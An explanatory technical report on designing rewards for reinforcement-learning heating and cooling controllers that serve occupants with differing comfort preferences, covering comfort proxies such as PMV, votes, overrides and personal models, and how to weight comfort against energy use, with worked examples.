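# Designing rewards for reinforcement-learning controllers whose users have different preferences

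## The controller, its reward and the people it serves

A reinforcement-learning controller is a program that learns by trial and error how to run a piece of equipment. At each step it receives a number, called the reward, and over many steps it settles on the behaviour that brings the largest total. Researchers have tried the method on heat pumps, office fan units, whole smart homes and driver-assistance systems in cars. Most of the work relevant to differences between users concerns heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC).

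The reward function is the rule that produces the number, and the designer uses it to specify what the equipment is for. In a building, the equipment serves the people inside, whom building researchers call occupants, whether they live there, work there or exist only in a simulation. Occupants want different things, and any reward function implies some way of handling those differences, even if its designer never thought about them.

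### One thermostat, step by step

Suppose a thermostat decides every so often whether to run the heating. Its state is the information it has at that moment, such as the room temperature, the outdoor temperature, the time of day and whether anybody is home. Its action is to heat or to wait. The room then warms or cools, partly because of the action and partly because of the weather, and the thermostat receives a new state and a reward. The policy is the learned rule for choosing an action in each state.

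Real systems have the same parts, but more of them. The office controller in *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) sets the fan in each of seven zones every five minutes. Its inputs are the air temperature, the number of people and their activity in each zone, along with the weather and the condition of the equipment. It loses reward for discomfort, power use and changing the fans too much.

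The controller never observes the complete state. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) point out in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* that sensors measure only part of a building's thermal condition, so designers usually add past readings and forecasts to the state. The occupant's preferences are also hidden, and weather forecasts don't reveal them.

A thermostat that considered only the next reward would never heat a room in advance, since heating costs something now and pays off later. Reinforcement learning deals with this by adding up future rewards and shrinking each one more the later it comes. The total, or discounted return, is

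G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1. Suppose it is six in the morning, the bedroom is cold and its occupant wakes at seven. An hour of heating costs 1. An hour awake in a cold room costs 4, and heating that starts at seven comes too late to help. Stop the clock at eight. Heating at six brings −1 and then 0, a return of −1. Waiting brings 0 and then −4, which at γ = 0.9 makes a return of −3.6, so the thermostat should heat. With γ below 0.25 the sum comes out the other way, and the occupant wakes in the cold every morning.

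Q-learning is one of the simplest ways to find such a policy. Suman, Etemad and Rivest (2021), in *Potential Impacts of Smart Homes on Human Behavior*, used it to train a simulated smart home. The program keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. The entry Q(s, a) is its current estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. After every step it corrects the entry it has just used:

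Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, "max" picks the best entry in the row for s′, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves. Suppose α is 0.5, both six o'clock entries are zero, and the table already holds −4 for a cold room at seven. One morning of waiting moves the entry for waiting to −1.8, and one morning of heating moves the entry for heating to −0.5. After enough mornings the two settle at −3.6 and −1, and the policy is to take the action with the larger entry. During training the program must also try actions that look worse, since trying them is the only way to find out whether some are better. Suman and colleagues' program acted at random with a probability that shrank as training went on.

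A table is practical only for a modest number of states. Larger systems replace it with a neural network that estimates the entries, or add a second network that picks the action directly, but the reward plays the same role in all of them. Designers usually train controllers in a simulator, because trial and error in an occupied building is expensive and exposes occupants to the controller's mistakes. Many controllers are never used outside the simulator. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of the studies involved a real building. Much of the evidence about how these controllers treat people therefore comes from simulated occupants, who are represented by formulas.

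### What the reward stands in for

The designer would like to reward the controller for keeping the occupant content, but no sensor measures contentment. Reward specification means choosing a measurable substitute and deciding how to weigh it against energy, money or wear on the equipment.

The simplest substitute is a temperature range. The home controller in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) receives no comfort penalty when a zone is between 20 and 26 °C. Outside that range, the penalty grows in proportion to the distance from it. The designers considered Predicted Mean Vote (PMV), a richer formula that predicts the average thermal sensation of a large group, but their test building lacked the sensors for it.

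Another approach is to penalize the controller when people intervene. In the smart home that Suman and colleagues built, the controller receives a reward of −1 every time the simulated occupant changes the temperature or humidity. *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (2025) likewise replaces the preset temperature with a discomfort penalty based on occupants' interventions and their frequency.

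None of these is the same as contentment. The difference matters because, as Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues write, "the agent maximises the reward exactly as written". In the reward used in *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026), the comfort term is zero during unoccupied periods, whatever the temperature. This is a sensible way to save energy in an empty building. But if somebody stays late when the schedule lists the building as empty, the controller lets the room go cold without any malfunction, because heating lowers the reward and the person's discomfort doesn't. The −1 for each change also has a flaw, since an occupant who has given up on the thermostat produces the same score as one who is delighted with it.

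A better learning algorithm does not close this gap; it only maximizes the wrong quantity more reliably. Some evidence, from a single simulated house, also suggests that the algorithm matters less than how the designer writes the objective and its limits. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) compared three control methods, two of them reinforcement learning, for a house in Brussels with a heat pump. At the heaviest of the twelve comfort weights tested, the methods differed by at most 2% in energy use. Rewriting comfort as a strict limit instead of a weighted cost changed energy use by 7 to 33%.

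### How people differ

People differ in the conditions they prefer, what they are doing, what they will give up for comfort, and how readily they give the controller feedback. A designer who doesn't distinguish between these differences will tend to address the wrong one.

Users differ most obviously in their preferences. In *The effects of a novel personal comfort system on thermal comfort*, participants controlled their own heating devices. Two of them chose similar settings when the room was between 17 and 21 °C, but quite different ones between 21 and 25 °C. Across the group, people still perceived the temperature differently after the researchers allowed for age and body mass index, and these differences were larger near the neutral point than away from it. So people agree more about a cold room than about a mild one, which is a problem because most controllers aim for a mild room.

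A person's thermal needs change with activity from one hour to the next. An active body gives off more heat, which comfort formulas include as the metabolic rate. Suman and colleagues set this rate at 1.0 for rest, 1.3 for leisure and 1.8 for a workout, where 1 is roughly a person sitting quietly. *Evaluation of Thermal Control Based on Spatial Thermal Comfort* (2025) reports PMV estimates for four participants under control at 23 °C. The estimates differed from person to person with activity, clothing and position in the room, so the same thermostat reading corresponded to different thermal experiences. Body heat also warms the room, and the simulator in *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* calculates that heat from whether people are sitting, standing or walking.

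Users also have to weigh comfort against their energy bills. *A Mechanism Design Approach for Coordination of Thermostatically Controlled Loads* (2015) models each user as choosing an amount of energy a that maximises V(a) − Pa, where P is the price of energy and V(a) is the comfort that the energy provides. V depends on private information, so the system's operator does not know it. *Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) simulates two extreme occupants, one who cares only about the cost of heating and one who cares only about comfort. Most people are presumably somewhere in between, and their everyday actions may reveal little about where. In *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments*, Pathak, Kang and colleagues (2025) sent short phone surveys to the adults in 20 US homes and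 collected 220 explanations for actions such as changing the thermostat or opening a window, only one of which mentioned money.

Designers can easily overlook how ready people are to give feedback, because they see only the feedback that arrives. In *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, Kane and Sharma (2019) modelled how long people wait before making an override, which is a manual change to a setting that the controller chose. On average, a change of 2 °F (about 1.1 °C) came after about 30 minutes, and a change of 8 °F (about 4.4 °C) after 15. People seem to respond faster when they are more uncomfortable, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to learn from overrides.

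The average hides a good deal, though. *CityLearn v2* (2024), which describes a simulator for groups of buildings, mentions a case study in which 7 of 20 occupants raised their setpoints at times that had no correlation with any environmental variable. The survey by Pathak and colleagues suggests why. In it, 47% of the explanations were at least partly about something other than thermal comfort, such as a bedtime routine, a spouse or a video call that was hard to hear. A controller that learns from overrides therefore learns about comfort, habit and temperament at once. Someone who turns up the thermostat as soon as they feel cold looks harder to please in the override record than someone equally cold who puts on a jumper.

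### Between people, over time, and in one room

*FaiR-IoT* (Elmalaki, 2021), which presents a learning system for smart homes and driver assistance, uses the example of a thermostat to distinguish three situations. One person's preferred temperature may change even when their mood and activity stay the same. Different people may feel the same temperature differently, so one reward function with one set of parameters works well for some and badly for others. Several people sharing a house may also want different temperatures at the same time.

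Differences between people and changes in one person over time need different remedies. In the first case the controller lacks information about who is in the room, while in the second its information becomes outdated. A change of activity is easier to handle if a sensor can detect it, because the designer can add activity to the state without changing the reward function. But if someone doing the same activity starts to prefer a warmer room, the reward itself has changed, and a policy that has stopped learning will keep serving the old preference.

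Conflict differs from both because it persists even with perfect information. It is also ordinary. Sintov, White and Walpole (2019), in *Thermostat wars?*, gathered 1,568 diary entries from 112 people in shared households in Columbus, Ohio, and sorted their discussions about temperature into conflicts, compromises and agreements. Thermostat adjustments were more likely on days with a compromise or an agreement. So an adjustment that a controller logs as one person's preference may be a compromise on a temperature that neither person would have chosen alone.

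### Ana and Ben

Two invented occupants, Ana and Ben, illustrate the difficulty. Ana is comfortable from 20 to 22 °C and likes 21 °C best, while Ben is comfortable from 24 to 26 °C and likes 25 °C best. For now, they are alike in every other way, including what they do, how they feel about the bill and how quickly they complain.

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* uses a comfort range of 20 to 26 °C, which includes temperatures that suit Ana and others that suit Ben. In winter, however, the cheapest way to avoid a comfort penalty is to hold the room near 20 °C, which is just warm enough for Ana but four degrees too cold for Ben. In a hot summer, the cheapest way is to hold it at 26 °C, which is fine for Ben but four degrees too warm for Ana.

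If only Ana or Ben is in the room, there is a right temperature, but the controller can't choose it reliably without knowing which of them is there. The designer has to decide what the controller should do in the meantime and how it should find out. If both are in the room, at least one of them will be uncomfortable at any temperature, because their ranges do not overlap. The designer then has to decide what the controller should do even when it has every fact about both.

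## Choosing what stands in for comfort and activity

A designer has to base a comfort reward on something a sensor can measure or a person can report. The simplest option is a single thermometer reading, and the most demanding is a statistical model trained on one person's answers. *A reinforcement learning approach for thermostat setpoint preference learning* (2024) notes that many recent studies relied on predicted mean vote (PMV) or a constant comfort range, and that only a few used the changes people make to their thermostats.

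### Distance from a temperature band

A comfort band needs one thermometer per room. The penalty depends on how far outside the band the room is:

d = max(0, T − T_high) + max(0, T_low − T)

With Ana's band of 20 to 22 °C, a room at 23.5 °C gives d = 1.5 and a room at 21 °C gives d = 0.

Cho, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *Occupant-Adaptive Indoor Environmental Controller Using DQN*, used a penalty of 100 to keep a simulated Seoul apartment between 23 and 26 °C. The trained controller kept both air-conditioned rooms in that range whenever the simulated occupant was at home. But the occupant was a rule based on the same limits, which turned the air conditioner on above 26 °C and off below 23 °C. The experiment shows that a controller can learn to keep rooms within a set range, but it did not test whether that range suits anyone.

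The main weakness of this signal is that the temperature limits usually come from a standard or the designer's judgement, and the thermometer can't show whether they suit the person in the room. Air temperature also leaves out much of what people feel. Someone sitting beside a cold window loses heat to the glass even when the thermostat on the far wall reads a comfortable 21 °C.

### Predicted Mean Vote and its six inputs

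Predicted mean vote (PMV) accounts for more of the factors that affect thermal comfort than air temperature alone does. Povl Ole Fanger developed it from laboratory experiments and published it in 1970. The formula estimates how much heat a body produces and how much it loses to its surroundings, then converts the difference into a score from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot). Four of its inputs describe the room: air temperature, air speed, humidity and mean radiant temperature, which is roughly the average temperature of the surrounding surfaces. The other two are the person's metabolic rate and clothing insulation, which is measured in clo (a business suit is about 1 clo).

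Predicted Percentage Dissatisfied (PPD), the share of people expected to be uncomfortable, follows from PMV alone:

PPD = 100 − 95 × exp(−0.03353 PMV⁴ − 0.2179 PMV²)

The formula gives 5% dissatisfied at a PMV of 0, about 10% at ±0.5 and about 26% at ±1. The percentage never falls below 5%, so under this formula no temperature satisfies everyone. Designers turn either PMV or this percentage into a reward by negating it, taking the absolute value of PMV first so that the controller is penalized for both cold and heat.

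Some of the inputs used to estimate comfort are expensive or difficult to measure. Kim, Schiavon and Brager (2018) explain in *Personal comfort models* that buildings seldom monitor radiant temperature or air speed because accurate instruments are expensive. They considered clothing and metabolic rate impossible to collect automatically, so most designers assume values for them. Those assumptions determine what the controller aims for. In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Thermal Comfort*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Korkusuz (2024) assumed clothing insulation of 1.1 clo and a metabolic rate of 1.4, which put the simulated occupant's ideal temperature at about 20 to 22 °C. A real occupant in a T-shirt would want a warmer room, but the sensors would not detect the error.

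PMV predicts the mean vote of a group, so it doesn't reflect differences in individual preference. Suppose Ana and Ben sit in the same room, in the same clothes, doing the same work. Ana wants 21 °C and Ben wants 25 °C, but all six inputs are the same for both, so PMV is also the same. If PMV is zero at 23 °C, a controller rewarded with −|PMV| will hold the room at 23 °C even when only one of them is there, although that temperature is outside both their ranges.

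Tartarini and Schiavon (2025) complain in *On the accuracy of ASHRAE and ISO PMV models* that the standards never give a minimum size for the group that PMV averages over, so nobody can tell whether the formula applies to a room with one person. The current international standard, ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2025), does not help much. It replaced the 2005 edition and dropped that edition's text on adaptation and diversity. For people with special requirements, such as physical disabilities, it refers readers to a separate standard.

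### How often PMV is right

Researchers can check PMV against votes that people cast on how warm or cold they feel while instruments record the conditions. The largest collection of such votes is the Global Thermal Comfort Database II of ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV* found that PMV matched the vote 34% of the time and missed by one step of the scale on average. It was about equally inaccurate in air-conditioned, naturally ventilated and mixed buildings. PPD failed to predict how many people were dissatisfied. A simple model that used only air temperature was more accurate on the same database, which is a reason to hesitate before buying sensors for PMV's other five inputs.

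Tartarini and Schiavon used that database to compare the version of PMV in the 2005 ISO standard with the one in ASHRAE's 2023 standard. The two versions differ mainly when air is moving. Both predicted about a third of the votes correctly. For people who felt warm, hot or cold, they were correct 5% of the time or less, compared with 14% for random guessing among the seven steps. About 42% of the votes in the database were "neutral", so predicting "neutral" every time would have been more accurate than either version.

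The results from China are similar. Du, Lian and colleagues (2022) checked PMV against 41,977 records in *Evaluation of the accuracy of PMV and its several revised models*. PMV was right for 41.2% of the records from air-conditioned buildings and 31.9% of those from buildings running without heating or cooling. Its accuracy did not exceed 60% for any climate zone, building type or mode of operation they examined. Three revised versions, which allow for people getting used to their climate, improved accuracy by no more than 5%.

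These figures are a little unfair to PMV because they compare a prediction of a group's average vote with individual votes. PMV predicts the average better. The median gap between Tartarini and Schiavon's votes and either version of PMV was less than half a step. PMV may be a reasonable signal for a large open-plan office, but a home thermostat serves only one person or a few, so the error for individuals is what matters there.

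The errors at the ends of the scale also matter for control. Tartarini and Schiavon recommend using PMV only between −0.5 and +0.5, to judge whether a large group would find a room neutral. They found that outside this range, PMV indicates which side of neutral people are on but not how far. A reward of −|PMV| depends on that distance, because the controller trades it off against energy use.

*Learning Personalized Thermal Preferences via Bayesian Active Learning with Unimodality Constraints* (Awalgaonkar, Bilionis and colleagues, 2019) puts the difference between people's preferred temperatures at up to about 3 °C. This figure was not measured directly. It was converted from an earlier analysis of field studies, which found that individual responses have a standard deviation of around one step on the seven-step scale, or roughly 3 °C. A standard deviation is not a maximum, so some people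 will differ by more. If 3 °C really is the typical spread around the average, then two people four degrees apart, like Ana and Ben, are not unusual. Some of the spread, though, must come from the same person voting differently on different days.

### Activity through the metabolic rate

PMV already accounts for activity through metabolic rate, and a higher rate lowers the comfortable temperature. The controller still needs a way to find out what people are doing.

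For each zone, the office study *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* computes a separate PPD for people sitting, standing and walking, using the matching metabolic rates, and then averages over everyone in the building:

PPD_mean = (1/N) × Σ n(i, c) × PPD(i, c)

Here n(i, c) is the number of people in zone i doing activity c, and N is the total number of people. If N is zero, the discomfort is zero. Suppose eight people are sitting, with a PPD of 6%, and two are walking, with a PPD of 26%. The average PPD is (8 × 6 + 2 × 26) / 10, or 10%.

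On one simulated day, the trained controller increased cooling shortly before people went from sitting to walking at about 12:30. Its PPD averaged 7.1% over occupied periods, compared with 9.9% for the best of the other methods. The controller also used a new prediction model and a new learning method, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from accounting for activity.

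The formula has some gaps. The designers fixed clothing at 0.63 clo, humidity at 40% and air speed at 0.15 metres per second, and they assumed that the walls were as warm as the air, so everyone sitting in a zone has the same PPD. Averaging the two walkers with the eight sitters also masks some of the walkers' discomfort. And PMV mainly describes steady conditions, but a person who crosses the office for a coffee sits down again before their body has adjusted to walking.

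Monitoring occupants also reduces their privacy. The designers based their simulator on a real office where ceiling cameras recorded occupancy. Office workers may put up with cameras, but few people would want them in a bedroom, where the right heating depends heavily on whether someone is sleeping or getting dressed.

Activity has to affect the reward if it is to change the target temperature. Adding it only to the controller's state does little when the reward is a fixed temperature band, because the best temperature is then the same for someone asleep and someone exercising. The controller can use the activity reading only to anticipate body heat.

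### Changing only the definition of comfort

Does it matter to the controller's behaviour whether comfort means a band or PMV? Zaregarizi and Yavari (2026), in *PIRS*, set out to isolate this. Their reward adds up terms for energy, comfort and the electricity grid, with weights of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. In one version the comfort term is the distance from a band around the thermostat setting. In the other, called PIRS for "physics-informed reward shaping", it is

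1 − |PMV| / 3

which is 1 at neutral and 0 at either end of the scale. They assumed a metabolic rate of 1.2, with clothing of 0.5 clo from June to September and 1.0 clo otherwise. The weights and the learning method stayed the same. They trained each version five times on five simulated homes in CityLearn and compared it with a simple rule-based controller.

| Measure, relative to the rule-based controller | Band | PMV |
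|---|---|---|
| Electricity cost | 1.11 | 1.15 |
| Carbon emissions | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| Electricity consumption | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| Hour-to-hour swings in demand | 1.55 | 1.78 |
| Daily peak demand | 0.96 | 1.06 |

Lower scores are better, so the PMV version did slightly worse on every measure, and none of them measures comfort. Zaregarizi and Yavari emphasize that PIRS did much better than two other rewards, one with no comfort term and one based on the distance from 21 °C. But those two rewards also used different weights, with little or none on the grid, so the comparison doesn't isolate the definition of comfort.

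The more serious problem is that the controller had no influence over comfort. The dataset contains no indoor temperature, so Zaregarizi and Yavari used the outdoor temperature to calculate PMV. They acknowledge this and argue that the comparison remains valid because every version used the same substitute. But the dataset comes from a competition in which the task was to charge and discharge a battery in each home, according to *The CityLearn Challenge 2022* (Nweye, Nagy and colleagues, 2023). In *Actions in the schema.json file*, a question on the competition's forum, VanK pointed out that the settings file switches off the heating and cooling actions and that the data list those loads as zero. *MERLIN* (2023), which applied the same simulator to 17 homes with batteries, explains that the simulator meets each building's load whatever the controller does.

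Charging a battery does not change the weather. The comfort term therefore adds the same amount to the return of every policy:

G_new = G_old + (a sum that no action affects)

The policy with the largest G_old also has the largest G_new. The same is true with a band, since the controller can't change the indoor temperature either. The best policy here is therefore the same with PMV, a band or no comfort term. The differences in the table must come from training, so the experiment can't show whether PMV makes a better reward than a band. A designer planning a similar comparison can first start the simulator twice from the same state, take different actions, and check whether the comfort value changes.

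### Asking people to vote

Comfort votes don't require a physical model, but the wording of the question matters. Surveys usually ask about sensation (from cold to hot), acceptability, or preference (warmer, no change or cooler). Kim and colleagues report that personal comfort research has relied on sensation far more than the other two, because of its link to PMV, and that researchers then assume a neutral vote means the person is comfortable.

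Researchers often count people who feel slightly warm or slightly cool as comfortable. In the ASHRAE database, Tartarini and Schiavon found that 68% of the people who felt slightly warm wanted to be cooler, and 54% of those who felt slightly cool wanted to be warmer. A reward that uses this assumption is therefore wrong about most of them. Acceptability is an even weaker standard, since people may accept a room that is merely, as Kim and colleagues put it, "not bad enough to complain". Both groups of researchers favour basing control on preference, because whether people want to be warmer or cooler shows which way to change the temperature.

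An answer of "cooler" doesn't indicate how much cooler the room should be. Ana would give that answer at both 23 °C and 28 °C. Awalgaonkar and colleagues deal with this by assuming that each person has a hidden utility function u(x), which measures their satisfaction at room temperature x and has a single peak. "Warmer" means that u is rising at the current temperature, "cooler" that it is falling, and "satisfied" that it is flat. If Ben answers "warmer" at 22 °C and "cooler" at 27 °C, his peak lies between those temperatures. The program then tries the temperature with the largest expected improvement in satisfaction.

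The method needed between 5 and 11 votes to find a preferred temperature, whereas an earlier study that the paper cites needed more than 90. Each vote followed 30 minutes at the new temperature, so 11 votes take at least five and a half hours. The researchers had first considered asking people to compare two temperatures directly. They decided against this after pilot studies, because the room took about half an hour to change temperature and people had probably forgotten how the first temperature felt by then.

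The main drawback of voting is that it tries occupants' patience. Kim and colleagues mention a laboratory study that collected votes every ten minutes, which they consider unrealistic in practice, and field studies that collected them hourly or a few times a day. A controller that acts every five or fifteen minutes will receive no vote after most of its actions, so either most steps have no comfort reward or a model has to fill in the missing votes.

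### Overrides, and what silence means

Overrides can indicate comfort without a survey, because the thermostat already records them and users have a practical reason to make them. Designers usually convert them into a reward of −1 per change, as Suman and colleagues did in their smart home.

Korkusuz tested how much a controller can learn from this. The setting was one simulated room in Amsterdam, with a new thermostat setting every 15 minutes for a year. One controller received −|PMV|. The other received −1 whenever a simulated occupant complained by using the thermostat, and 0 otherwise. The probability of a complaint in each step depended on PMV, written here as x:

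P = min(k [exp(s₁x − c₁) + exp(−s₂x − c₂)], 1)

k represents the person's general readiness to complain. The s values set how steeply complaints rise with heat and with cold, and the c values set how much of each the person will tolerate. Korkusuz treated heat and cold symmetrically, so the occupant's ideal PMV was 0.

In tests on a year of weather from Groningen, the controller with the PMV reward held the room near 21 °C and kept PMV within ±0.2. For the same person, the controller trained on complaints settled near 25 °C, about four degrees warmer, although it kept PMV within ±0.6, close to the ±0.5 that standards usually accept.

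The complaint signal was faint. With k at 0.1 and the thesis's default values of 1 for s and 2 for c, the formula gives about 2.6 complaints a day when PMV is 0 and about 3.1 when it is 0.6. The controller had to detect this difference of half a complaint a day, but the daily count varies by more than that through chance alone. Korkusuz adds that a −1 doesn't show whether the user is too warm or too cold, or how bad the discomfort is.

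Removing the pointless complaints did not help. In a second version, where the occupant never complained at a PMV of 0, the controller raised the setting to about 28 °C and PMV reached as high as 1. Making the occupant more ready to complain did not reliably improve control either. These results come from one simulated person and one random seed, and Korkusuz found that the result depended heavily on when training stopped, so the exact temperatures deserve little weight. The lack of direction in the complaints is a more general problem. A designer can partly fix it by recording the sign and size of each real override, such as turning the heating up by two degrees, rather than only that an override happened.

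A lack of overrides is harder to interpret. In the simulation by Cho and colleagues, the occupant overrides the controller every time it misses the preferred range, so a lack of overrides always means the occupant is comfortable. In a real building, it may also mean that nobody is there or that the person has given up.

An occupancy sensor can rule out absence as the reason nobody adjusts the controls, but it can't detect whether the people present are comfortable or have given up. In *User Feedback-based Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle Comfort Control*, Petre (2018) notes that people respond to thermal discomfort physiologically, by sweating or shivering, as well as by changing their surroundings, and only some of these responses involve the controls. The reward can even encourage resignation, because if a controller keeps undoing people's changes, some of them will stop making changes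 and the reward will go up. Asking for an occasional vote after a long period without changes would help distinguish contented people from resigned ones, but it would interrupt them.

Overrides also give some people's discomfort more weight than others'. In Korkusuz's formula, doubling k doubles the expected penalty for the same discomfort, as long as the probability stays below 1. A controller trained on a whole household's overrides will therefore favour whoever overrides it most readily.

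### Personal comfort models and body sensors

A personal comfort model predicts one person's response instead of a group average. It learns from that person's feedback and other data the building records, and it can keep learning as new feedback comes in. It is useful in a reward because it estimates comfort at every step, including the many steps when the person gives no feedback.

The best direct comparison with PMV here comes from *Personal comfort models*, a field study that shares its main title with the framework by Kim and colleagues. It followed 38 people in an office building who had their own heating and cooling devices. Models trained on each person's data predicted that person's thermal preference with a median accuracy of 0.73, compared with 0.51 for PMV and for adaptive models, which derive a comfortable indoor temperature from the weather outside. In the office's mild conditions,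 PMV and adaptive models were only slightly better than random guessing. The 0.51 is not comparable with the 34% from the ASHRAE database, because predicting a preference is a different task from picking one of seven sensations.

The same study found that people's use of their devices was the most informative single type of data, ahead of environmental conditions and the settings of the building's equipment. Behaviour can therefore replace much of the surveying. Behaviour seems to work better here than in the Delft experiment, perhaps because a personal device is easy to adjust and affects nobody else, and because the models could also use other measurements.

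These models need data from each new person before they are useful, and the amount varies a lot. Among the studies that Kim and colleagues reviewed, one model's error settled after 10 votes, while another model kept improving up to 90. Most of the studies were small, and several had ten participants or fewer. A model can also go out of date, so one of the reviewed methods deletes votes older than 30 days when a new one arrives for a similar temperature.

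Body sensors provide more data without requiring more questions. Ihianle, Manu and colleagues (2026), in *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention*, used an existing dataset of 14 people who wore sensors for heart rate, skin temperature at the wrist and ankle, and the temperature close to the body. For each person, they trained a model that gives the probabilities of wanting it cooler, unchanged or warmer. The comfort part of the reward is the model's probability of "no change" after the controller acts.

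Accuracy ranged from about 0.39 to 0.93 across participants. A model can have high accuracy without learning when a person is uncomfortable. If somebody votes "no change" nine times out of ten, a model that always predicts "no change" is 90% accurate. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With the set of inputs that gave the best average accuracy, no participant's model had a kappa above 0.30, and nine of the 14 had a kappa of 0.11 or lower. One participant's model had an accuracy of 0.89 but a kappa of 0, the same kappa as a model that always gives the same answer.

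Using such a model in a reward can do harm. If the constant answer is "no change", the comfort term stays high whatever the controller does, and the controller learns to leave the equipment alone. Predicted comfort will still look excellent, because the same model supplies the prediction. Ihianle and colleagues also compared the controllers' actions with people's actual votes, and a designer needs a check of that kind before using a personal comfort model in the reward.

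## Writing the reward and setting its weights

A heating controller rewarded only for comfort would use any amount of energy to achieve it, so designers also penalize energy use. They usually weight the penalties for discomfort and energy use and add them together. The weights determine how cold a room may get before heating it is worth the energy, and people disagree about that.

### The standard formula

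Campoy-Nieves, Manjavacas and colleagues (2024), in *Sinergym*, describe a free program for training controllers in simulated buildings. Its default reward is

r = −ω·λP·P − (1 − ω)·λC·d

P is the power that the equipment draws, in watts, and d is how far the room temperature is outside the comfort band, in degrees. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, is the importance of energy, and comfort has weight 1 − ω. The best possible reward is zero, which requires a comfortable room and no power use.

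The scaling constants λP and λC are needed because power in watts and discomfort in degrees differ greatly in size. A heater may draw 2,000 W in a room that is 2 °C too cold, and if the designer added 2,000 and 2, the discomfort would barely affect the sum. With λP = 0.0001 and λC = 1, the heater contributes 0.2 and the discomfort 2.

Suppose Ana's bedroom is at 18.5 °C, which is 1.5 °C below her band, and the heater is running at 2,000 W. With ω = 0.5, the reward is −0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.85, and the cold accounts for 0.75 of the 0.85 penalty.

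Papers differ on whether ω multiplies energy or comfort, so a weight of 0.75 can apply to energy in one paper and to comfort in another. In this report, ω is always the weight on energy.

### What a weight implies about tolerance

Consider a single step in which the controller can either leave the heater off or run it at power P and bring the room into the band. Leaving it off costs (1 − ω)·λC·d, and running it costs ω·λP·P. Heating is therefore worthwhile once

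d > ω·λP·P / ((1 − ω)·λC)

With the same 2,000 W heater and the same constants, the break-even points are:

| Weight on energy (ω) | Discomfort at which heating pays |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 °C |
| 0.5 | 0.2 °C |
| 0.75 | 0.6 °C |
| 0.9 | 1.8 °C |
| 0.99 | 19.8 °C |

A designer who sets ω to 0.9 makes Ana, whose band starts at 20 °C, put up with 18.2 °C before the heater comes on. Few people would guess this from the number. The scale is also very uneven, so a slider for ω in an occupant's app would do almost nothing over most of its range and then switch the heating off near the end.

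The calculation also works backwards. If an occupant would accept being 1 °C too cold to avoid using 2,000 W, the matching weight is

ω = λC·d / (λC·d + λP·P) = 1 / 1.2 ≈ 0.83

People can probably answer a question about degrees more easily than one about ω.

The break-even point is an exchange rate between watts and degrees, and it doesn't predict the room temperature. Rooms hold heat, so one step of heating also makes later steps more comfortable. If one step prevents the same discomfort for five steps, heating is worthwhile at about a fifth of the break-even distance, which is 0.36 °C at ω = 0.9. A weak heater increases the distance at which heating is worthwhile, because each step removes only part of the discomfort.

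### The shape of the comfort term

The default formula penalizes every degree outside the band equally. Other rewards use different curves. The table shows the unweighted penalty at four distances, using a simple version of each curve. The Gaussian has a width of 1 °C.

| Comfort term | 0.5 °C | 1 °C | 2 °C | 4 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: d | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Squared: d² | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
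| Exponential: exp(d) − 1 | 0.65 | 1.7 | 6.4 | 54 |
| Gaussian: 1 − exp(−d²/2) | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| All-or-nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The linear term can lead to abrupt behaviour over long periods. Suppose that keeping a room one degree warmer takes an extra 200 W on average. At ω = 0.9, letting the temperature fall one degree below the band raises the reward by 0.018 per step through lower energy use but lowers it by 0.1 through the temperature penalty, so the controller holds the room at the edge of the band. At ω = 0.99, the energy gain is about 0.02 and the penalty is 0.01, so letting the room cool increases the reward. Because the penalty is linear, the same is true of each further degree, and in this simplified case the controller turns the heating off altogether instead of settling slightly below the band.

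A squared term produces compromises, because each further degree costs more than the last. If k is the power saved per degree, the temperature settles at

d = ω·λP·k / (2(1 − ω)·λC)

In the same room, that is 0.09 °C outside the band at ω = 0.9 and about 1 °C at ω = 0.99. The drawback is that the reward barely penalizes small discomforts, so the controller gains little reward by removing them.

The exponential term is similar to the linear one near the comfort band but grows steeply farther away. This discourages extreme temperatures, but when the equipment can't keep up, the comfort penalty becomes so large that the weight on energy hardly matters. In *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control*, Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues (2024) chose the linear term over Sinergym's exponential one so that neither comfort nor energy use would dominate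 by default.

With a Gaussian term, the penalty levels off far from the comfortable temperature. Warming a room from four degrees too cold to three raises the score by only 0.01, while the last degree before comfort raises it by 0.39. The reward for a small improvement is therefore smallest for the person who is coldest. The controller may still heat the room if its horizon is long enough to include the reward for reaching comfort.

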